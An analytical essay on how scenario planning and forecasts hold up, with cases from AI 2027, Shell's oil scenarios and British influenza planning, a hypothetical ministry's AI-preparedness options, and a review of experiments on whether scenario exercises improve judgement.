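*AI 2027* still has a year to run, but Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario whose period is almost over. In "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from 2021, he described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its record and lists some exceptions:

- The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, and Kokotajlo had expected it in mid-2024.
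- AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, when he had expected it in 2025.
- He expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which failed to appear.

The first two errors are about timing, and both events came earlier than forecast. A planner who had prepared for export controls would have been working on the right problem, but would have had over a year less to prepare than expected. The third error is different, because anyone who spent money on countering a wave of propaganda would have gained little from waiting longer.

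The reviewer, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his assessment is not independent. People also tend to remember a successful scenario and forget the others written at the same time. Nobody kept a comparable record of what other well-informed people expected in 2021, so it is hard to tell how much of the post was unusual foresight and how much was common opinion among people who followed the field closely.

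### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain's influenza planning, which Mengesha and colleagues cite as a warning, went wrong in a different way. Officials rightly expected a pandemic but had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

Isolating people as soon as they feel ill may not stop an outbreak if many infections happen before symptoms appear. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If only a tenth of those infections happen before symptoms, isolation cuts the average number of people each case infects to 0.3, and the outbreak dies out. If half do, the average falls only to 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing even if everyone follows the plan perfectly.

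A more accurate date would not have helped, because the plan depended on a part of the mechanism that differed from the forecast. A detailed plan can make matters worse if officials keep following it after the facts have changed.

Mengesha and colleagues call the response ineffective. That is probably too sweeping, since hospital beds and stockpiled masks are useful in either kind of pandemic. Their point about the range of scenarios is stronger. An official review recommended that the government prepare for a wider variety of scenarios and pay more attention to how one failure leads to another.

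### Conditions for lasting use

The table compares the three main cases claim by claim.

| Claim | Shell, September 1972 | AI 2027, so far | British influenza planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Largely right | Early part supported, explosive part untested | Wrong about how the disease would spread |
| Order of events | Partly wrong | Coding right, China's response missing | Of little importance |
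| Date | About two years too late | Somewhat too early in 2025, still open for 2027 | No particular year needed |
| Magnitude | Substantial price rise expected, and a roughly fourfold one came | Revenue ahead, benchmarks behind | A severe pandemic, as feared |
| Action | Mostly useful at any date | None recommended | Much of it poorly suited to COVID-19 |

A scenario can stay useful after its forecast fails if the mechanism it describes still holds, the action based on it still works despite the error in the date, and someone notices in time that events have diverged from the scenario.

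A scenario's mechanism has to be right only in the parts the action depends on. Shell's managers needed to be right that the world had little spare oil, but it mattered less whether producers held back oil for financial reasons or because of a war. British planners needed to be right about when infected people become infectious. A planner can find the parts that matter by changing one step in the scenario at a time and asking whether the action would still work.

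Tolerance for a wrong date is easier to calculate. Suppose an action is ready at date R and stops being useful at date U, and the scenario puts the event at date D. The event can then come early by D − R or late by U − D before the action fails. For the ministry, this gives:

| Action | Scenario date (D) | Ready (R) | Useful until (U) | Can be early by | Can be late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
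| Fast | Mid-2029 | January 2028 | End of 2030 | 18 months | 18 months |
| Slow | Mid-2034 | January 2033 | End of 2036, unless parliament renews the budget | 18 months | 30 months |
| Approve the conditions for spending the reserve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2027 | No limit, if the ministry keeps a reserve | 24 months | Any length of time |

The same calculation applies to pace. The scenario puts the event in mid-2029, 30 months after January 2027, and Fast's team is useful from month 12 to month 48. Fast therefore works if reality moves at between 63% (30/48) and 250% (30/12) of the scenario's pace. If reality moved at 65% of that pace, as it did for *AI 2027* in its first year, the event would come in about November 2030, only about two months before the team went out of date. At 60%, the team would already be out of date when the event came.

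Noticing in time means noticing while a correction can still take effect. If a replacement for Fast's team takes a year to build, the ministry has to see by the end of 2029 that events are happening later than forecast. In 1973, Shell's planners similarly saw that economies were booming, dropped a scenario that depended on a decade of low growth, and told managers they had less time than they had thought. When an epidemic doubles every few days, even an alert government can be too late to replace its plan, so it needs more than one plan before the outbreak begins.

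If an action would be useful on almost any AI timeline, nobody has to track timelines very closely. Close monitoring is most valuable for actions that lose their usefulness over time, such as hiring a team whose tests go out of date.

### What would count against a scenario

One objection is that if a scenario can miss its dates, get the politics wrong and still be called "useful", its supporters may never have to admit that it was a bad one. Even a baseless prediction can start a valuable conversation, so starting one doesn't show that a scenario was good.

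A scenario can be refuted, because its mechanism, order, dates, magnitudes and actions can each fail a test. A supporter who gives up one of them should have to say so. The objection that scenarios can't be refuted does hold against anyone who changes the claim after the event. A writer who asks at the start to be judged on predictive accuracy can't reasonably fall back on "it made people think" once the predictions fail. The claim that a scenario improved a decision needs its own evidence, starting with a written record of what the decision-makers intended to do before they read the scenario.

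Measuring the pace of events against a scenario creates a risk of excusing a wrong forecast as a late one. At 0.3 times the speed of *AI 2027*, takeoff would begin in early 2031, 70 months after publication, and someone could still describe the scenario as accurate but slow. The method includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has no threshold for deciding when they are.

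Their recent forecasts also include a condition that could excuse a miss. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that since August their dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but if a government or company slows AI down by any amount, a late arrival no longer clearly counts against the forecast. The forecasters could address this by defining in advance what counts as a slowdown and publishing how likely they think one is.

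Wack did something like this for the oil shock. He said it could be delayed if reserves as large as the Middle East's were discovered in a region that could readily spend the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized control of the producers. If either had happened, his managers would have known before the scenario's date that its forecast was likely to fail.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but criticizes the prediction as too vague and lacking intermediate steps. The post defines the prediction more precisely, estimates its chance of coming true at about 6%, and describes what progress would have to look like along the way. Intermediate steps can show that a forecast is wrong early enough for people to change their plans.

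Sceptics need to be as precise. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a critic of *AI 2027*, predicts, among other things, that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving". Publishing these predictions in advance is commendable, but readers could disagree about whether METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace already counts as meaningful self-improvement. Stating how large a speed-up would count as meaningful would have prevented that disagreement.

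The ministry could attach a page like this to Early acceleration when it adopts the scenario:

| Claim | What would discredit it | Deadline | What the ministry does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Outside evaluators put AI's contribution below 1.3 times at every developer they can measure | End of 2027 | Drops the scenario |
| Small incidents come before a large one | A large incident comes first | None | Stops counting on a warning |
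| Advanced AI arrives in mid-2029 | It has not arrived | End of 2030 | Keeps the mechanism and recalculates the date |
| Specialists on call can help within two weeks | Fewer than 10 of the 20 answer an unannounced call | End of 2028 | Replaces the arrangement |

The ministry drops the scenario entirely only if its mechanism proves wrong. Someone has to set this rule beforehand, because after a miss there will always be a reason to think the failed claim was minor. As with rival causal models, a test is worth setting only if the scenario's supporters and opponents expect different results.

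### The harm a vivid scenario can do

A vivid scenario can fix people's attention on one date or one story, which psychologists call anchoring. In November 2025, *AI 2027* had to add a note to its website explaining that its writers didn't know when AGI would arrive. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* says that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events take longer.

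Institutions become anchored too. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used to plan for national emergencies concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities that officials drew up from them was also weighted toward terrorism. Sarma and colleagues warn against the opposite temptation to plan around comfortable futures that seem probable. Planning around either vivid disasters or comfortable trends can crowd out other possibilities.

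The second danger is lost credibility. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the most likely year the authors gave in 2025 with later medians or model outputs. The objection is correct, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had still moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months. By November his expectations had moved back towards 2027. A conscientious forecaster should revise often in response to new evidence, but a reader who sees only the headlines may conclude that Kokotajlo is guessing.

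Zvi argues that past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next. That is true for someone choosing a plan, but people who can't judge the technical evidence have little to go on except the forecaster's record, so it is unreasonable to ask them to ignore it. A writer can protect some of their trust by putting the probability next to the date and leaving the year out of the title.

Finally, a forecast can alter what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and list it among the limitations of current AI forecasting. Shell told the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption, and its planners concluded that those governments would react only after it happened. If the governments had cut oil use in 1972, the shock might have been milder, and Shell's scenarios might now look alarmist.

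Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 10% chance if governments take precautions. If she publishes only the 40% figure and governments then take precautions, there is a 90% chance that the disaster doesn't happen and she looks wrong. Publishing both figures avoids this, because people can see which one applies. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because decision-makers need to know how their choices would change the outcome.

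A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. For example, two governments might each decide to race to build advanced AI only if they think the other is more likely than not to race. Both will race if a forecaster they trust puts the chance of a race at 60%, and neither will if the forecaster puts it at 40%. Either forecast would appear accurate afterwards, so a good record would not prove that the forecaster had understood the situation.

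Real governments have other reasons to race or to hold back, and nobody has measured how far *AI 2027* has influenced them. *AI 2027* does include a second, more hopeful ending, which shows readers that the outcome depends on a choice. As a further precaution, planners can treat publication as an event in the scenario. Before releasing Early acceleration, the ministry could ask people to play a rival government, an investor and an AI developer who have each just read it, and see what they do next.

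## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Most of the evidence that scenario exercises work comes from stories about companies. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how a scenario of a deregulated global market convinced UPS managers to invest in retail locations, but nobody knows what they would have done without it. A few researchers have run experiments, often on students, with conflicting results.

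People who say that an exercise worked may mean any of three things:

- **More accurate forecasts:** participants' estimates end up closer to what happens.
- **Changed beliefs:** participants think differently afterwards, or are more or less confident.
- **Better decisions:** participants choose options that serve their aims better, given what they could have known.

Changes in belief, more accurate forecasts and better decisions can each occur without the others. The minister's probability of Early acceleration could rise from 30% to 50% without changing the best choice, and nobody would know for years whether the new figure was more accurate. Researchers have mostly measured changes in belief and in stated preferences. A few have scored forecasts, but researchers have compared decisions with a known right answer only in artificial tasks.

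### Confidence and beliefs

Two sets of experiments from the 1990s on how scenarios affect confidence gave opposite results. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less confident. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. A detailed story seems more likely than it is, which would weaken people's confidence in the future they already expect.

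Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. Someone who gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, should be right about nine times. If nine ranges already contain the answer, widening them only makes them less informative. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so widening them was probably an improvement. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the questions for longer.

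Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), who did have a control group, asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts 50 years ahead of things such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used scenarios were more confident than those who had not. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

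Phadnis and colleagues then tested working experts, mostly company owners, transport executives and government planners. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years, including highways, rail lines and ports. In two of the workshops, participants said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were, before seeing any scenario. They answered again after studying one randomly assigned scenario, and a third time after hearing how the investments did in the other scenarios.

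At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements during the workshop, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. A planner who looked only at the average would have concluded that the workshop had no effect.

Experts who studied a single scenario tended to change their views in the direction it favoured. When the port's experts changed their minds about an investment that did well in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 31% for investments that did badly. An official who reads only Early acceleration will therefore probably view Fast more favourably, whatever the chance of an early arrival. Part of the port result may be circular, because the experts' own group votes determined which investments counted as doing well or badly.

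Experts were also less likely to change judgements they had been certain about. In both workshops, they changed about 36% of the judgements they had made with complete or high certainty, and about three quarters of the rest. Some of that gap comes from the scale, since someone who already supports an investment with the highest confidence can't become more favourable. But the gap may also mean that exercises have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider.

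Chermack and colleagues cite other research on mental models, in which participants came to see more factors as important, thought more in terms of whole systems and trusted each other more. These are changes in belief, and a richer mental model can still be wrong. In the experiments in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, people who produced more than one explanation for something were more willing to delay action and look for information, but some also felt they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations.

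### Forecast accuracy

Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts, and he put some of the experts through a scenario exercise. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a question about whether Canada would break up. When Tetlock asked it directly, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he then divided the possible outcomes into many scenarios, combining separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

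The effect was worst among the forecasters Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. They normally forecast more accurately than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. But the foxes' probabilities for the scenarios added up to 2.09, and after they adjusted these to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a country will break up. A scenario exercise then lists four ways it could break up, and the expert gives each a 15% chance, for a total of 60%. The exercise also lists two ways the country could stay together, and the expert gives each a 45% chance, for a total of 90%. The figures add up to 150%, so the expert divides them all by 1.5, and the chance of a break-up becomes 40%. It has risen by ten percentage points without new evidence, partly because the exercise listed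 more ways to break up than to stay together.

Tetlock's result is a reason not to ask people for a probability for every scenario. It is a much weaker reason not to use scenarios to test a plan, because testing doesn't require those probabilities. If the ministry estimates the chance of an early arrival before scenario writing starts, it only has to ask for a reason when someone later wants to change the estimate.

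Scenarios can also make forecasts worse when nobody assigns them probabilities. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to produce. All the students saw 20 weeks of past demand, and two thirds also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product.

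Students' forecasts were off by an average of 17 units without scenarios and about 24 with them. Students with scenarios also made worse production plans. Their two groups had expected sales of 628 and 643 units, compared with 665 for students without scenarios. Nearly all the students were overconfident, and the scenarios did not change that. The students who read the scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

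The scenarios seem to have strengthened the common mistake of reading too much into the latest number in a series. If demand had just risen, students apparently believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one, and if it had just fallen they did the opposite.

Scenarios could not have improved the forecasts in this experiment, because Goodwin and colleagues had generated the demand figures at random around a fixed average of 125, so the best forecast was always 125. A real scenario may contain useful information, but an official who has just read about a record time horizon could still make the same mistake by believing the Early acceleration scenario because it fits the latest measurement.

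Teaching people to build scenarios may work better than giving them finished ones. The Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies, trained its volunteers for less than an hour a year. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, some learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned scenario development. He calls the training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases helped. The scenario course covered assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which may have helped as much as imagining different futures.

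### Decisions

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded, for instance as a gain or a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions. Such ratings are weak evidence, because Goodwin's students also thought well of scenarios that had made their plans worse.

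*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

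This is the most relevant experiment for the ministry, because it measures choices rather than opinions about the exercise. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on the decision rule. Someone with reliable probabilities who wanted the highest expected value might have been right to choose a less robust strategy. Lempert also helped develop Robust Decision Making, so he had a stake in the result.

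Scenarios may also help people abandon a failing strategy. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation game who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch, mainly because they came to believe in a new strategy. The size of the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Switching was the right decision in this game because players had to change strategy to succeed. Managers don't usually know whether they should switch, and an exercise that makes switching easier could also lead them to abandon a good strategy too soon.

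In their third workshop, at a federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how to fund 13 types of transport infrastructure. The choices ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money and deciding later. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after the experts had seen all the scenarios. The next most popular option, which was more flexible, rose from 12% to 23%.

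That shift resembles moving from Slow to Staged, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as independent although they came from only 27 people. The questionnaire also showed the experts which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the organisers wanted. More flexible options are not always better, since a road that is already failing may need repairs whichever scenario comes true.

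None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. A day of discussion with other experts might have changed as many minds without any scenarios. The ministry could include everyone and still have a control group by inviting 40 officials and running the exercise for 20 of them, chosen at random, a week before the rest. Just before the second session, all 40 would choose between Fast, Slow and Staged. In groups this small, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

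Companies care most about their performance, but it is the hardest outcome to attribute to scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful firms may be more likely to pay for such exercises. If 40 of 100 strong firms and 20 of 100 weak ones used scenarios, 67% of users would be strong firms, compared with 43% of non-users, even if scenarios had no effect. Recording which firms use scenarios and then measuring their profits years later would rule out the possibility that those profits paid for the exercise, but good management could still explain both the use of scenarios and the profits.

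### Scenarios and forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people forecast the answers to questions that have deadlines and clear outcomes, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. Tournaments measure accuracy directly, which scenario exercises seldom do. Organisers can also average many forecasts, which is often more useful than improving any single forecaster. In Tetlock's project, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of hedgehogs, and the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of foxes.

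Structured thinking by itself has a weaker record. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a test of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which analysts compare the evidence for rival explanations. Analysts trained in the method judged the usefulness of information better, but were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Averaging the analysts' answers and correcting them statistically were more promising.

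Tournaments are also limited, because a planner may have to wait decades to learn who was right and the answers are only as useful as the questions. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, so even the nuclear result only weakly supports long-range forecasts of AI.

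The two approaches can complement each other, because scenarios can provide questions for forecasters to answer. From the Early acceleration scenario, for example, the ministry could ask whether an outside evaluator will find by the end of 2027 that a second leading developer is progressing at twice its earlier rate. It can then ask forecasters how likely an early arrival would be if the answer is yes, and if it is no. If they say 50% and 15%, the question is worth following, because Staged is the best choice at 50% and Slow is best at 15%. If they say 40% and 25%, Staged is best either way, and the forecasters can work on something else.

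Schoemaker and Phadnis also suggest that some of the best indicators for a set of scenarios may be private ones, which organisations could get from expert panels or from prediction markets created for the purpose. The experiments described above don't test whether such combinations lead to better decisions than either method alone.

There is even less evidence on exercises about AI. RAND's published results from its AGI exercises mainly record what players recommended, and include no comparison with similar people who hadn't played. Chermack and colleagues call the use of AI in developing scenarios "under-explored". They received several papers on AI for their 2026 special issue on scenario planning, but none passed review. For now, planners who use a language model to draft scenarios can reasonably claim that it saves time, but not that it improves anyone's judgement.

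### Why organisations leave exercises unused

An organisation doesn't benefit from better judgement if the people who acquire it can't influence decisions. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American transport company whose senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives. One engineer explained that the company had trained them to argue from evidence and data, and that the scenarios might "come across as fiction".

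A scenario exercise that goes unused can make the next one harder to run. At a city water utility, the planners gave finished scenarios to operational managers, most of whom didn't know what to do with them. Ten years later, few people were interested when somebody proposed a new exercise to help the utility become carbon neutral by 2050.

Legal requirements don't solve the problem. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. Companies may do more in private than they publish. But the study also suggests that firms learn less when they leave the work to outside consultants, and more detailed reports wouldn't fix that.

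According to *Looking back on looking forward*, a European Environment Agency review, even well-made scenarios can fail to affect a public body's policies if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or have no proper place in the organisation.

Schoemaker and Phadnis contrast these failures with Alchemy, a chemical producer that used scenarios to plan its supply chain in Asia and the Pacific around 2011. The supply-chain heads of 18 business units took part, and the company tested its existing strategy against four scenarios. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were advancing smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. Shell needed training and a redesigned planning system, as well as senior managers' support, to make scenario planning last.

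Schoemaker and Phadnis know the failures at the transport company and the water utility first-hand, but they don't count how often exercises fail. One of them also founded a scenario-planning company. Their account of Alchemy draws on a published case study that Phadnis co-wrote and on an evaluation from mid-2014, but Alchemy's managers might have dropped the narrower projects without any scenarios. The explanation is still plausible, because in each failure the scenarios reached people who had no obvious decision to use them for. The ministry has an advantage here because it began with a deadline and a choice between three options.

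### A checklist for a finished exercise

| Question | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Did participants write down their estimates and preferred option beforehand? | At the port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements while average confidence stayed the same |
| Did everyone work through more than one scenario before choosing? | After one scenario, experts tended to favour whatever did well in it |
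| Do the probabilities add up to 100%, and can people explain any change from their first estimates? | Tetlock's experts reached an average total of 158%, and foxes forecast less accurately after correcting theirs |
| Did people take seriously the scenario that contradicts the latest news? | Goodwin's students apparently ignored the one that didn't fit the most recent figure |
| Did those who were most certain at the start have to answer the best case against their view? | Experts changed only about 36% of their most confident judgements |
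| Is there evidence of success besides participants' praise? | Goodwin's students found the scenarios useful, but made worse forecasts and plans |
| Would similar people have changed their minds without the exercise? | Schoemaker, without a control group, and Kuhn and Sniezek, with one, got opposite results on confidence |
| Can someone name a budget, contract or rule that changed, and who changed it? | The water utility's managers didn't know what to do with their scenarios, and most of the Australian companies gave few details of how they had used theirs |
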